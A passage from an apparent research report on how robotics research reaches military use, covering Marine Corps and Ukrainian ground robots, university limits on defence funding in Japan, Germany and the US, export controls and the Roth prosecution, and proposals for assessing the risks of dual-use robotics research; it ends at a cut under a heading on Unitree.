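Robotic Research later renamed itself Forterra. In January 2025 the Marine Corps paid Oshkosh to install Forterra's newer software, which lets the launcher drive itself without a lead vehicle, according to Marine Corps Times (2025). Shephard's *New ROGUE-Fires contract moves programme forward* puts the deal at $29.9 million for 48 launchers. A $92 million award for the next version followed in June 2026, with deliveries until 2031, and Forterra (2026) promised "greater lethality at scale". Oshkosh also promotes the vehicle, which was built for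 missiles, for resupply, according to Defense and Munitions.

The table shows what connects each step to an earlier one.

| Step | Companies | Driving software | Link to an earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving race, 2004 | Oshkosh | TerraMax's own system | – |
| Army convoy trucks, from 2018 | Robotic Research, Oshkosh | Leader-follower software | Moderate: Oshkosh worked on both, but no document shows that race software carried over |
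| Missile launcher, 2021 | Oshkosh | A version of the convoy software | Strong: the Army describes the transfer |
| Newer launchers, 2025–2026 | Oshkosh, Forterra | Forterra's AutoDrive | Strong: the same launcher, and the convoy supplier under its new name |
| Air-defence supply vehicles, 2026 | Overland AI | Overland's OverDrive | None to the races or the convoy trucks |

The last row is a contract that Overland AI announced on 29 June 2026. According to GeekWire, the company will build just over a dozen autonomous vehicles for the Marine Corps for $19.7 million and deliver the first in early 2027. The vehicles will start by bringing supplies to the Marine Air Defense Integrated System, a pair of armoured trucks that shoot down drones and aircraft with cannon and Stinger missiles. Overland's methods trace back to RACER and to Army-funded research at the University of Washington.

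Bringing shells to a gun does not by itself meet the definition of lethal use, any more than driving an ammunition truck does. But the Marine Corps does not seem to regard the vehicles as ordinary trucks. Joe Klocek, who manages the air-defence programme, said they would extend the "lethality of our air defense units", Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Overland's chief executive, Byron Boots, said of the supply role that "we may build on it from there", according to DefenseScoop's *Overland AI lands Pentagon contract to produce autonomous ground vehicles*. Overland has already fitted about 30 payloads to its vehicles, and Boots said customers could mount almost anything within the limits of size, weight and power. The contract makes it easy to change the vehicles' role, but nothing announced so far involves arming them.

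### The last kilometres in Ukraine

In Ukraine, drones watch the roads behind the front and attack almost anything that moves. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that trucks can therefore bring food, water, batteries and ammunition only part of the way. Crews then move the load to pickups, next to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally onto soldiers' backs. Each transfer shrinks the load and gives Russian observers a pattern to notice. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions, and the wounded have to cross the same ground to get out.

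Ground robots took over this last stretch. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a change from one-off experiments to thousands of vehicles within two years. Ukraine's government paid for its first ground robots in November 2024 and opened the first school for their operators the same month. More than 200 Ukrainian companies now make them. Ukraine is therefore good evidence of how armies arm supply robots, but it offers little evidence of where American research money went.

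The robots are slow, and many are destroyed. One wounded soldier lay trapped near Russian positions for 33 days while his unit sent robots to fetch him. Mines, drones and gunfire destroyed six. The seventh was damaged but brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre journey. A manufacturer told an interviewer in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. Commanders accept such losses because they would otherwise have to send a driver or a stretcher team over the same ground.

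*The Robot Medics of Ukraine’s Frontline* (Small Wars Journal, September 2025) described the robots' effect on frontline medicine as "incipient". A year later, Bidochko reports, the 3rd Assault Brigade said that robots carried out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and the dead. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025, and a year later they were delivering 300 tons a month.

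### How many missions, and how many of them armed

Ukraine's defence ministry counts robot missions through DELTA, the army's digital battlefield management system. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) lists the ministry's monthly totals for supply and evacuation missions.

| 2026 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | 7,511 | 7,960 | 9,072 | 11,028 | 14,059 | 16,664 | 19,940 | 25,143 |

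These figures add up to 111,377, which fits the ministry's total of 112,000 by early September, reported in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026*. The total through July plus two-thirds of August is about 103,000, which also fits Bidochko's figure of more than 100,000 frontline missions by 20 August. Her figure therefore probably leaves out combat, although she does not restrict it to supply and evacuation. The Insider's *Robots in arms*, however, gives 22,000 missions for the first quarter, about 2,500 fewer than the ministry. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* includes combat in the August figure, which the ministry labels as only supply and evacuation.

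The growth in missions is real but may be somewhat exaggerated. Between January and May the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230, which by itself would produce many more missions. But units can exchange points from verified missions for equipment, so they have a reason to record every trip. Verification should limit invented missions but would not correct for trips that units used to leave unrecorded.

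No national figure for combat missions accompanies these totals. The best guide is the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion for ground robots. About 95% of its robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2% are combat. If every unit had the same mix, the 111,377 missions over eight months would include about 2,300 combat missions. That is a rough guess, because a brigade with a specialised battalion may use robots in combat more often than others do.

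The 2% figure also understates lethal use. About 3% of tasks are not supply, evacuation or combat, and Bidochko lists minelaying among the jobs that robots do best. A robot that lays mines is working as part of a weapon even if it never meets the enemy. Most deliveries also include ammunition along with food and water. Bidochko considers the fleet mainly a substitute for labour rather than an increase in firepower. That description fits the evacuations best, and it fits the ammunition runs only in that someone would otherwise have carried the same shells.

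Russia uses supply robots too, though much less often. Bidochko counts at least 32 Russian models, with confirmed combat use for at least 20. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, also gives a lower official tally of 3,213 since the invasion began in 2022. Since the count for the longer period is smaller, the two counts must measure different things, such as robots hit and robots destroyed.

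### Assaults without infantry

Armed robots were fighting in Ukraine while the supply fleet was still small. In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade carried out the first documented assault on Russian positions using only ground robots and drones. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that in July 2025 Russian soldiers surrendered to the 3rd Assault Brigade after an operation using only drones and ground robots. Some units also drove robots full of explosives into trenches and detonated them, much as Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot in 2016.

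In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that robots and drones had captured a position and taken prisoners without infantry, and called it the first such case. That claim is hard to accept given the 2025 surrender, unless he meant the first time machines had both taken ground and captured its defenders.

The attacks then became more ambitious. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines near Dobropillya and hidden in a few small buildings. Operators killed all five with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying heavy machine guns. The Russians never heard the robots coming, whereas the Marines had found LS3 too noisy.

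In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried a ground robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit on the Black Sea, where special forces had landed in person two years earlier. The robot had a 7.62-millimetre machine gun and AI-assisted targeting. Bidochko writes that it drove ashore and engaged targets, while Noone considers the raid's outcome unclear. The fighters who ran the mission thought it was probably the first of its kind.

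"Robots alone" means that no soldiers went forward, but people still steered the machines. The head of the Ukrainian company Ark Robotics estimated that at most 1% of the systems in combat were truly autonomous. Most of the rest follow preset routes or avoid simple obstacles while an operator makes the important decisions.

Armed robots also hold positions and protect supply routes. One with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days, according to the Lowy Institute. The CEPA think tank describes Ukrainian robots that shoot Russian drones lying in wait beside roads where earlier supply robots were destroyed, so that other robots can deliver food.

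### Why arming was quick and most robots stayed unarmed

Most of these supply robots look like flatbed trolleys on caterpillar tracks, and a gun fits easily on the flat deck. A robot that can carry a wounded soldier can lift about 100 kilograms. An infantry machine gun weighs around 10, which leaves plenty of capacity for a motorised mount, cameras and ammunition. The battery that drives the tracks can also power the mount. The robot already has a video and command link, as did the TALON, which American technicians armed in about a month. On Kinburn the gun came as a ready-made module called the Wolly.

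Fighting with such a robot is much harder than mounting a gun on it. A supply robot follows a known route and makes few decisions, while an armed robot has to find hidden people and react before they do, over a link that often fails. Operators use radio, Starlink satellite terminals, fibre-optic cable and aerial relays, depending on distance and jamming. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute told Noone that better links, especially Starlink, let ground robots move from supply to combat. But Bidochko reports that Starlink often can't carry enough video for a combat robot even without interference, and since mid-2026 Russia has used systems that jam it.

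Supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the zone that drones watch, and robots rarely exceed 15 kilometres an hour, so a 20-kilometre trip usually takes at least 80 minutes each way. If the video fails, a supply robot may get stuck in a crater with its cargo. If an armed robot loses its video during an attack, the enemy can also destroy it or take its gun.

The army can also kill more cheaply with small attack drones, which fly over the mud and craters that stop a ground vehicle. PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* forecasts that Ukrainian production of these drones will reach five million in 2026. They can't bring back a wounded soldier, so ground robots are most useful for carrying heavy loads, and commanders have used them for that.

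Official purchasing is nonetheless starting to include armed robots. In August 2026 Ukraine opened its first tenders for ground robots built to the ministry's specifications, covering both supply and strike models (Mukhina, 2026, *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications*). A U.S. Army assessment of the Khartiia assault in 2025 recommended pairing ground robots with aerial drones and giving engineers robotic tools for breaching obstacles.

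The next improvements could remove some of the limits that have kept most robots unarmed. Ukrainian developers are working on navigation without GPS, recognition of hazards and threats, and software that lets a robot continue or return when its control link fails. Supply crews need all of these so that one operator can run several robots through heavy jamming, and armed robots need them too. Tollast expects Ukraine to solve the problem at scale, although even the best machine vision still fails on churned-up ground.

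## University rules under pressure, 2015–2026

The war in Ukraine, where supply robots came into wide use, also led European governments to ask universities for more defence research. In Japan the pressure began earlier, in 2015. After 1945, Japanese and German universities had limited military funding or research for military purposes, and governments have since weakened those limits with new funding and laws. American universities' bans on secret research have changed less, because they never stopped the Pentagon from funding open research.

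### Japan's defence fund

In 2015 Japan's defence ministry began to fund university research directly for the first time. According to Altmann and colleagues, the ministry's procurement agency looks for projects that are likely to help develop military equipment, although the research itself is basic.

The Science Council of Japan responded in 2017 by reaffirming its 1950 and 1967 vows to stay out of military research. It objected that officials would intervene too much in the research and asked for more money for civilian fields, in which scientists direct their own work and publish freely.

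The government and the ruling party then put open pressure on the Council, according to 信濃毎日新聞's *大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026), a regional newspaper editorial. In June 2025 parliament passed a law to turn the Council from a state body into a special public corporation, with support from the ruling bloc and one opposition party, The Japan Times reported. Six former presidents of the Council protested. Under the law, auditors and evaluators appointed by the prime minister monitor the Council, according to Japan Press Weekly (2025), which has ties to the Communist Party. The change took effect on 1 October 2026. The new president, Kazuto Kato, promised to protect the Council's independence, according to *学術会議が法人に/新会長「学術の独立性守る」* (2026) in the Communist Party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗. It is too early to tell whether the Council will still criticise defence research.

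Japan's government policy has moved the other way. The science plan for fiscal 2026 to 2030 is the first to promote dual-use research, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026). Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech* (2026) describes a July strategy that includes setting up research bases outside universities by fiscal 2030, where people from many institutions would work together. These bases could let professors do defence research while their campuses keep a ban, much as Stanford's classified work moved to a separate institute in 1969.

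Many universities no longer need that arrangement. In fiscal 2026 the defence fund drew a record 560 applications. Universities sent 291, more than twice as many as the year before, and won 30 of the 47 awards. About 10% of their applications succeeded, compared with 6% of the others. Shinshu University had barred its staff from applying because armed forces might use the results, but it reversed that policy in November 2025. It won three awards, including one for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. Shinshu says it reviewed the applications strictly, but the newspaper found its procedure unclear.

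信濃毎日新聞 blames the weakening of the Council and the decline in state grants since national universities became corporations in 2004. Neither fully explains why applications doubled in a single year, because the grants had been falling for two decades and the Council could never enforce its statements. But Shinshu changed its policy five months after parliament passed the law, so the Council's defeat may have made it easier for universities to act on financial reasons they already had.

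### Germany's civil clauses

Germany's civil clauses, which limit universities to civilian or peaceful research, used to match federal policy. As recently as 2020, the federal research ministry said it supported only civilian research. The ministry changed its position after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and in March 2024 it called for closer cooperation between civilian and military research institutions, with financial incentives. That year, a commission of experts proposed ending the separation between civilian and military research where appropriate.

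Bavaria went furthest with a 2024 law that pushes universities to cooperate with the army and explicitly rules out civil clauses. The 2025 federal coalition agreement promises to remove obstacles to dual-use research and to cooperation between civilian and military researchers. It directly concerns robotics departments because the technologies it promotes for the armed forces include AI and uncrewed systems, "including combat-capable" ones.

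Opponents of the clauses also argue that a clause might violate Article 5 of the German constitution, which protects freedom of research, by stopping a professor from choosing a military project. A joint committee of Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences took up this argument from a paper by a junior legal scholar. The committee thought that whether a clause violates Article 5 depends on its wording and on whether it is part of a state law or a university's voluntary declaration.

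Altmann and colleagues, who campaign for the clauses, reply that researchers aren't free either if a shortage of civilian money forces them into military work. They add that most clauses followed long debates among researchers, staff and students, and that students in Frankfurt voted on theirs. The constitutional objection is strongest against clauses that forbid individual projects and weakest against those that only state a university's aims. Bavaria's law raises a similar problem because it takes the decision away from universities.

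In February 2025 FONAS, an association of German-speaking scientists who work on disarmament, published a defence of the clauses. It argued that without them each scientist would have to make the ethical decision alone, while grants and career incentives increasingly favoured military topics. Benjamin Kuipers described the same problem in his account of colleagues whose work became more military with each renewed grant. FONAS also warned that secrecy rules on dual-use projects could exclude foreign researchers.

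That second warning matters most to laboratories that depend on other countries. In June 2024 the directors of DESY, a particle physics laboratory in Hamburg, opened a discussion about whether it should keep limiting itself to peaceful research, and opponents started a petition. One DESY physicist, Alexander Glazov, argued that military work would drive away foreign investment, and noted that Russia had paid about 27% of the construction cost of a large X-ray laser there. The example is awkward because DESY had already banned joint publications with Russian institutions over the war. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, provides a stronger argument. Its founding convention rules out work for military requirements. John Ellis, a physicist who has worked with CERN for decades, writes that when an institute does some military research, CERN cooperates with it only if a fence on its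 campus separates the military groups from the civilian ones. DESY might have to build such a fence to keep working with CERN, one of its closest partners.

The Academy of Media Arts Cologne went against the trend by adopting a new civil clause in 2024. Germany also has defence research despite these clauses, and the defence ministry has funded it at institutions such as the Fraunhofer Society since the mid-1950s.

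### European money with two purposes

In January 2024 the European Commission called for a special effort to promote research with both civilian and military aims. Its *ReArm Europe Plan/Readiness 2030* of March 2025 said the European Innovation Council, which backs new technology, and a planned fund for growing companies would invest in dual-use technologies. The German University Rectors' Conference objected that money meant for civilian research could end up in military projects.

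The change also undermines bans on military money, which work only if administrators can tell military funders from civilian ones. A robotics laboratory that refuses every defence ministry could still accept a European grant for a mapping drone, even if the funder chose the project partly for its military value. To keep the ban's original meaning, the university would have to examine the purpose of each grant, which requires the guesswork the ban was meant to avoid.

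Some of these changes began before the invasion of Ukraine. From the 1990s, Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, effectively barred government funding for military research at civilian institutions. In 2018 it began to allow such funding for work that did not support offensive weapons, and it has relaxed the rule further since.

Since December 2024, the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium has reviewed its international collaborations. It reportedly stops those that have dual-use potential and include partners in countries with serious human rights concerns. In spring 2025 its list of such countries was Iran, Israel and Russia. Such a rule can block a specific transfer, but it doesn't limit work with the university's own government.

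### Carnegie Mellon and Crusher

Carnegie Mellon University spent $466 million on research in fiscal 2022, of which $199 million came from the Pentagon, according to *State of the University*, a presentation by its president (Jahanian, 2023). The often-quoted figure of 42% comes from these numbers, though the share rounds to 43%. It exaggerates how much the academic departments depend on defence, because it includes the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored centre that the university runs. If the institute had spent $100 million of the defence money, for example, the Pentagon's share of everything else would have been 27%. ArcaMax's newer figure of about 60%, for fiscal 2024, is the Pentagon's share of federal money only.

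Carnegie Mellon University's main limit is its *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988), which covers all classified research and any project that delays publication by more than six months. Only "semi-autonomous units" without academic departments may do restricted work, and the policy names two, the Mellon Institute and the Software Engineering Institute. Professors can work in these units as consultants or on leave. Restricted work can't count towards a degree or a promotion until it is public, and students must receive written notice of this before they start. A research council reviews all restricted contracts every year and reports to the faculty and student senates.

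These rules protect students from spending years on research they can't publish. Like Stanford's 1969 guidelines, they apply regardless of what the research is for.

Crusher, a six-wheeled uncrewed vehicle that the university counted as non-weapons work, is an example of what this permits. It weighed 13,200 pounds empty and could carry 8,000 pounds of payload and armour. Engineers at the National Robotics Engineering Center, part of the university's Robotics Institute, built it in the mid-2000s as part of a DARPA-led effort worth roughly $35 million, as Howard reported.

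The National Robotics Engineering Center's brochure, *Crusher*, called the vehicle an "unmanned ground combat vehicle", advertised its 18-foot mast for covert surveillance and presented such vehicles as a source of "new war-fighting capabilities". Contractors on the Army's Future Combat Systems programme were among those invited to the tests, and Carnegie Mellon Today predicted that Crusher would influence that programme's uncrewed vehicles. The Army then ordered an updated version, according to AFCEA.

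The evidence that Crusher led to further Army vehicles is strong. None of these accounts mentions a gun on Crusher or its successor, so Crusher is not a documented case of lethal use. But a better test than the university's would be what the sponsor intended, which here was combat.

Carnegie Mellon still makes the distinction. In 2024 a spokesman told PublicSource, a Pittsburgh newsroom, that the university does not conduct weapons research. Its Pentagon awards then included more than $13 million for threat-recognition tools that could increase a soldier's "lethality and survivability" and about $5.4 million for delivering trauma care autonomously on the battlefield. Under the definition given earlier, threat recognition counts as lethal use if soldiers use it to choose what to shoot. The university has also become more open about its military role. On a 2026 web page, *Building Mission-ready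 Technology and Talent*, it promises to help move new technologies "to deployment".

### Pennsylvania and Ghost Robotics

The University of Pennsylvania decided in 2003 to keep its ban on classified research. *The right call on research policy* (2003), an editorial in the student newspaper The Daily Pennsylvanian, supported the decision, though it acknowledged that the money must have been tempting. It argued mainly that secret projects could unfairly exclude members of the university because of their nationality or medical history. This argument applies whatever the research is for, so people who disagree about weapons can still support it.

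The ban doesn't cover what the university earns from open research. Ben Williams of the drone company Exyn told 34th Street Magazine that Penn often takes shares in a start-up and licenses technology to it. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who teaches at Penn, said that anybody there who is building a weapon is "not doing it on Penn's time". That may be true of the research, but Penn has shares in Exyn, which now has a defence subsidiary, so it could still profit from military sales. A university could license technology on condition that it isn't used in weapons, which would bind the company for as long as it needed the patents.

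Ghost Robotics rented space at Pennovation Works, the University of Pennsylvania's office and laboratory complex, and belonged to a Penn programme for start-ups. In spring 2024, after reports that Israeli forces were using its walking robots in Gaza, activists began a campaign to remove it. A march on 13 April ended outside the company's offices. In June about a dozen people took a petition with more than 3,000 signatures into an engineering building, and campus police cited six of them for trespassing, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian. Students and faculty raised the matter again at a University Council meeting in December.

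On 22 January 2025 Ghost announced that it would move elsewhere in Philadelphia, citing growth and not mentioning the protests. The activists had demanded that it leave, but there is no evidence that Penn forced it out, and Ghost had just found a wealthy South Korean owner, which gave it other reasons to want more space. The move didn't stop Ghost from selling robots. Unlike Penn's 1969 sit-in, the 2024 campaign produced no new rule.

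Armed use of Ghost's robots in Gaza remains an allegation, but Billy Penn, a local news site, reported that soldiers apparently used them in operations to find and capture or kill militants. Using a robot this way is lethal use even if it carries no gun. The site also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Israeli military found the robots too heavy and expensive for tunnels and preferred small drones.

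### Students, democracy and individual choice

Refusing defence money altogether would avoid many of these problems, but part of the loss would fall on students. Horowitz points out that Pentagon grants pay for summer jobs and support undergraduate theses. A student protester who gave only the name Eric replied that a university's duty to the public does not depend on its material interests. Civilian grants could support students in the same way, so Horowitz's argument depends on whether civilian funders would replace the money, which they largely did not do after the Pentagon's cuts in the 1970s.

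Supporters of defence research also appeal to democracy. Carnegie Mellon's spokesman called contributing to national security part of the university's mission. Emelia Probasco, a veteran and researcher at Georgetown University, told PublicSource that much of the research is far removed from weapons, and that the world might be much worse if universities took no part. Ukraine has made this case more persuasive, because it is a democracy that depends on robots to supply its soldiers and evacuate the wounded. But the argument only justifies paying for defence research at institutions that want it, not a law like Bavaria's, which stops universities' own elected bodies from refusing it.

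Illah Nourbakhsh, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist who has avoided military funding, opposes rules on defence money because other research can also do harm. He prefers to teach students to judge for themselves, and has taught a course on ethics and technology for 30 years. Fewer than 1% of the university's employed graduates from 2020 to 2023 took a first job in the defence industry, though that figure excludes later job changes. Nourbakhsh admits that many colleagues can't follow his example because they have to raise their own research money. His approach therefore works better for students who have yet to choose a career than for professors whose laboratories already depend on the Pentagon.

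## Export controls and open publication, 1985–2026

A university can change its own rules on military research, but export controls are national law, and a professor who breaks them can go to prison. These controls do little to prevent capability drift because they restrict foreign access to a technology, not whether the funder's own forces use it to kill. An American laboratory needs no export licence to help the US Army arm a robot, but it may need one to let a foreign doctoral student see the same work.

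### What the lists cover

The United States controls exports through two sets of regulations. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) apply to weapons and related items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to nearly everything else, though most ordinary goods need no licence for export to most countries.

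Whether a ground robot falls under the munitions list or the Commerce Department's rules depends mainly on whether it is armed. The munitions list, as printed in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, includes ground vehicles that are armed or specially designed to fire weapons. It covers them whether a person or software drives them, and whether they are "wheeled, tracked, or multi-pedal", so a walking robot with a rifle belongs on it. The list also includes gun mounts, fire-control computers, kits specially designed to make a tank or a missile launcher driverless, and a few unarmed machines, such as armoured ambulances that accompany combat troops. Most other unarmed military vehicles fall under the Commerce Department's rules.

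The munitions list also covers developmental aircraft funded by the Pentagon, unless the contract identifies them as having both civil and military applications. The section on ground vehicles has no such funding clause. A contract that names disaster response as a purpose could therefore keep an unarmed experimental drone off the list, which gives universities and programme managers a legal reason to mention humanitarian uses. That wording would not exempt a drone designed to carry weapons, which the list covers separately.

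The European Union's dual-use regulation, last rewritten in 2021, resembles the EAR, but member states control arms exports under their own laws. The European and American dual-use lists both draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement, and both include long-endurance drones and robots hardened against heavy radiation. A robot built to enter a damaged reactor may therefore need a licence when an ordinary walking robot does not. Under the EU rules, authorities can also require a licence for an unlisted item meant for military equipment in a country under an arms embargo.

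### Exports that never leave the building

American law also treats some conversations as exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This is called a "deemed export". Explaining a design aloud can count as a release, as can letting someone inspect a machine closely enough to learn how it works. The release is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a professor who explains a controlled design to a Canadian student and an Iranian student may need a licence only for the Iranian student. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

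The EU rules mainly cover technology that leaves the Union. Emailing a listed design to a colleague in Shanghai is an export, but explaining it to a foreign student in Munich normally is not. Narrower rules on technical assistance can apply to visitors from outside the EU.

Most university robotics avoids these problems because of the fundamental research exclusion, which dates to a directive President Ronald Reagan signed in September 1985. Officials then feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American science for its weapons. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), cited a National Academies study that had found universities and open science contributed little to Soviet acquisitions. It made classification the means of controlling federally funded fundamental research and required agencies to decide whether to classify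 a project before awarding the money. It defined fundamental research as "basic and applied research" whose results scientists ordinarily publish, so Pentagon money for applied research does not by itself end the protection.

The directive made an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. Researchers today rely mainly on conditional exclusions in the export control regulations.

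The EAR version of the fundamental research exclusion, in BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, requires that researchers be free to publish. A sponsor may briefly review a draft to protect a patent or remove its own confidential information. According to Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research*, research loses the protection if the sponsor can hold back a paper "pending review" for longer than this requires, or if it chooses researchers by nationality. The ITAR version, in the Code of Federal Regulations, likewise does not cover university research if the researchers accept other limits on publication or if specific government controls protect the results.

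Even when a project meets these conditions, the exclusion covers the results of its research but not controlled information that a company lends the team for the work. The ITAR exclusion also doesn't cover a "defence service", which includes helping a foreign person to design or use a weapon. AUECO, an association of university export control officers, warned in 2014 that such help can need a licence even if it uses only public information.

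### One leg controller, four situations

A university laboratory might use an Army grant to write a controller for a four-legged robot, software that sets how hard each motor pushes to keep the robot upright on rubble. If the laboratory publishes the method and the code, neither of the two American export control systems covers them, so students of any nationality can work on the controller and any army can download it.

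Two years later, a defence contractor asks the laboratory to tune the controller for a robot with a rifle on its back. The rifle raises the robot's centre of gravity, and each shot pushes the body backwards, so the team has to measure the recoil and adjust the legs' response. The original code stays public, but the new measurements and settings do not qualify for the exclusion because the contract lets the sponsor block publication. Since the armed robot is on the munitions list, information needed to design it counts as controlled technical data.

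The table shows who would need a licence at each stage.

| What the laboratory does | Licence to include a foreign student? | Export licence for the US Army to use the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the controller and its code | No | No |
| Lets the sponsor check the paper for its own trade secrets, then publishes | No | No |
| Borrows a manufacturer's controlled motor data for the research | Perhaps, if the student sees the data | No |
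| Tunes the controller for the armed robot, with limits on publication | Yes | No |

The laboratory could comply with the law by giving the rifle work to American students only. A university with a ban on restricted research, such as Carnegie Mellon's, would have to keep the contract out of its academic departments because of the publication clause, not because of the rifle. If the sponsor dropped that clause, the legal position would be less clear, because the 1985 definition separates research from design and production. The university's lawyers would have to decide whether tuning a particular weapon is still research.

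### The professor who went to prison

John Reece Roth, an electrical engineer at the University of Tennessee, violated export controls in a project on drones. He consulted for and partly owned Atmospheric Glow Technologies, which one of his former students helped run. From 2004 the company held two contracts with the Air Force Research Laboratory's Munitions Directorate, according to the *Government's Trial Brief* from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The aim was to steer small drones with plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to change how air flows over a wing.

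According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that export controls applied to the second phase, and the contract barred foreign nationals from the project. He still wanted Xin Dai, a Chinese doctoral student, to work on it. The company at first gave the controlled data only to an American student, but Dai eventually received its weekly reports. An Iranian student also had access to the project's test apparatus.

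The university's export control officer concluded that the data were controlled and told Roth not to take them abroad. In May 2006 Roth flew to China with a printed report, more reports on a flash drive, and a laptop containing a DARPA proposal with controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files there, but Roth had Dai send him a paper with project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

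In 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of illegal export. The judge sentenced him to four years, which he began serving in 2012 after losing his appeals. Kidwell, the historian of the Air Force's investigators, describes the conviction in *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* as the first for a deemed export.

Roth argued on appeal that the data were not military because the next tests would use commercial aircraft. The court ruled that the project's final goal was a military drone, so the controls applied at every stage, including tests on civilian aircraft. The court also held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the munitions list. An honest mistake would have been a defence, but Roth had ignored repeated warnings.

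Roth's crime concerned who saw the data. The technology was meant for drones "operating as weapons or surveillance systems", according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*, and developing it for that purpose was legal. Roth could have done the same work if he had hired only Americans and not taken his files abroad.

### How open software reaches weapons

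Publication removes even this limit. Betaflight, the flight controller that Ukrainian manufacturers put in kamikaze drones, came from hobby drones. The pilot uses the sticks to set how fast the drone should rotate. Thousands of times a second, a sensor measures the actual rotation and the software changes the speed of each motor to correct the difference. An explosive charge makes the drone heavier and slower to respond, but the same calculation keeps it stable once an engineer adjusts a few settings.

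The Robot Operating System (ROS) reached armed forces in a more organised way, through a military version called ROS-M. ROS lets separate programs for cameras, maps and motors exchange data in standard formats, so an engineer can replace one without rewriting the others. The driving software on the Marine Corps' ROGUE Fires launcher builds on ROS-M. ROS was freely available, so the military could use it without asking the original developers.

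Righetti and Boulanin also report that for almost a decade armed groups, including the Islamic State, have used commercial drones with open software such as QGround, which plans and monitors flights. Open work can also add abilities such as camera navigation, automated targeting and swarming to armies' existing weapons.

This is strong evidence that open robotics software reaches weapons, but weaker evidence about defence-funded rescue research, because neither Betaflight nor QGround began as a Pentagon rescue project.

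### Righetti and Boulanin's proposals

Nuclear and biological research have rules on what laboratories may do and publish, and preprint servers for biology and medicine screen papers for dangerous content. Righetti and Boulanin find no equivalent in robotics, although anyone can build a crude armed robot from commercial parts. They say that closing off all research would be "very damaging" and suggest that roboticists assess each project before release.

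A team can use a risk matrix, rating the likelihood and severity of harm from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiplying the two. For the leg controller, suppose the team rates the severity of misuse 2, because an armed walking robot can kill people but the controller alone would not allow mass attacks. The likelihood depends on the form of release, as in these illustrative scores.

| Form of release | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Rating in the matrix |
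|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper with equations only | 1 | 2 | 2 | Low |
| Code that works on the laboratory's own robot | 2 | 2 | 4 | Medium |
| Tested package that runs on a cheap commercial robot | 3 | 2 | 6 | High |

The science is the same in every row, but the amount of engineering left for a stranger to do varies. At a low score the team publishes, and at a medium score it takes precautions. At a high score it has to reduce the risk drastically or hold the package back. The team should also weigh the benefits, such as giving a rescue service a robot that can cross rubble.

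The example matrix is inconsistent in a way that affects the third row. The grid labels a score of 6 as high, but the key beneath it lists 6 as both medium and high. A score of 3 is medium in the grid and low in the key. A laboratory eager to publish could choose the lower rating. The ratings are also subjective, so Righetti and Boulanin want people who might be harmed by misuse to take part in the assessment.

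Righetti and Boulanin suggest several precautions, including staged release, removing sensitive details, checking who wants the code and licences that forbid certain uses. Under the EAR, a laboratory that restricts its results can bring them back under export control. If it shares its code only with approved users, it may also have to check their nationality, although it could legally give the unrestricted code to everyone. Licences that forbid weapons conflict with the usual definition of open source, which doesn't allow a licence to exclude a field of use, and an army at war would have little reason to obey one. Righetti and Boulanin acknowledge that such self-imposed limits may lack a firm legal basis, but point out that they can apply in every country.

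Their wider plan has four parts:

- Teach dual-use risks in core robotics courses, where students design actual systems, as well as in separate ethics classes.
- Reward risk assessment, for example by making it a condition of grants or giving awards for it.
- Screen papers and control access to high-risk code according to agreed risk levels, with some applications barred from mainstream journals and conferences.
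- Agree on red lines, uses of robots that the profession rejects.

The third part would restrict research most and would be the hardest to agree on. Righetti and Boulanin recognise that governments, companies or laboratories could use screening as an excuse to close research. Their smaller proposal, for a professional body to record real cases of military use and misuse, may be more useful. GAO found that Pentagon managers stopped tracking projects after handing them over, and such a record would help to fill that gap.

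The plan does not specify how to treat the laboratory's own sponsor. Righetti and Boulanin write that military use is not necessarily misuse, so a team could leave its own army out of the likelihood score. A researcher who objects to an armed version would have to add that case to the assessment.

### Unitree and the limits on Chinese robots

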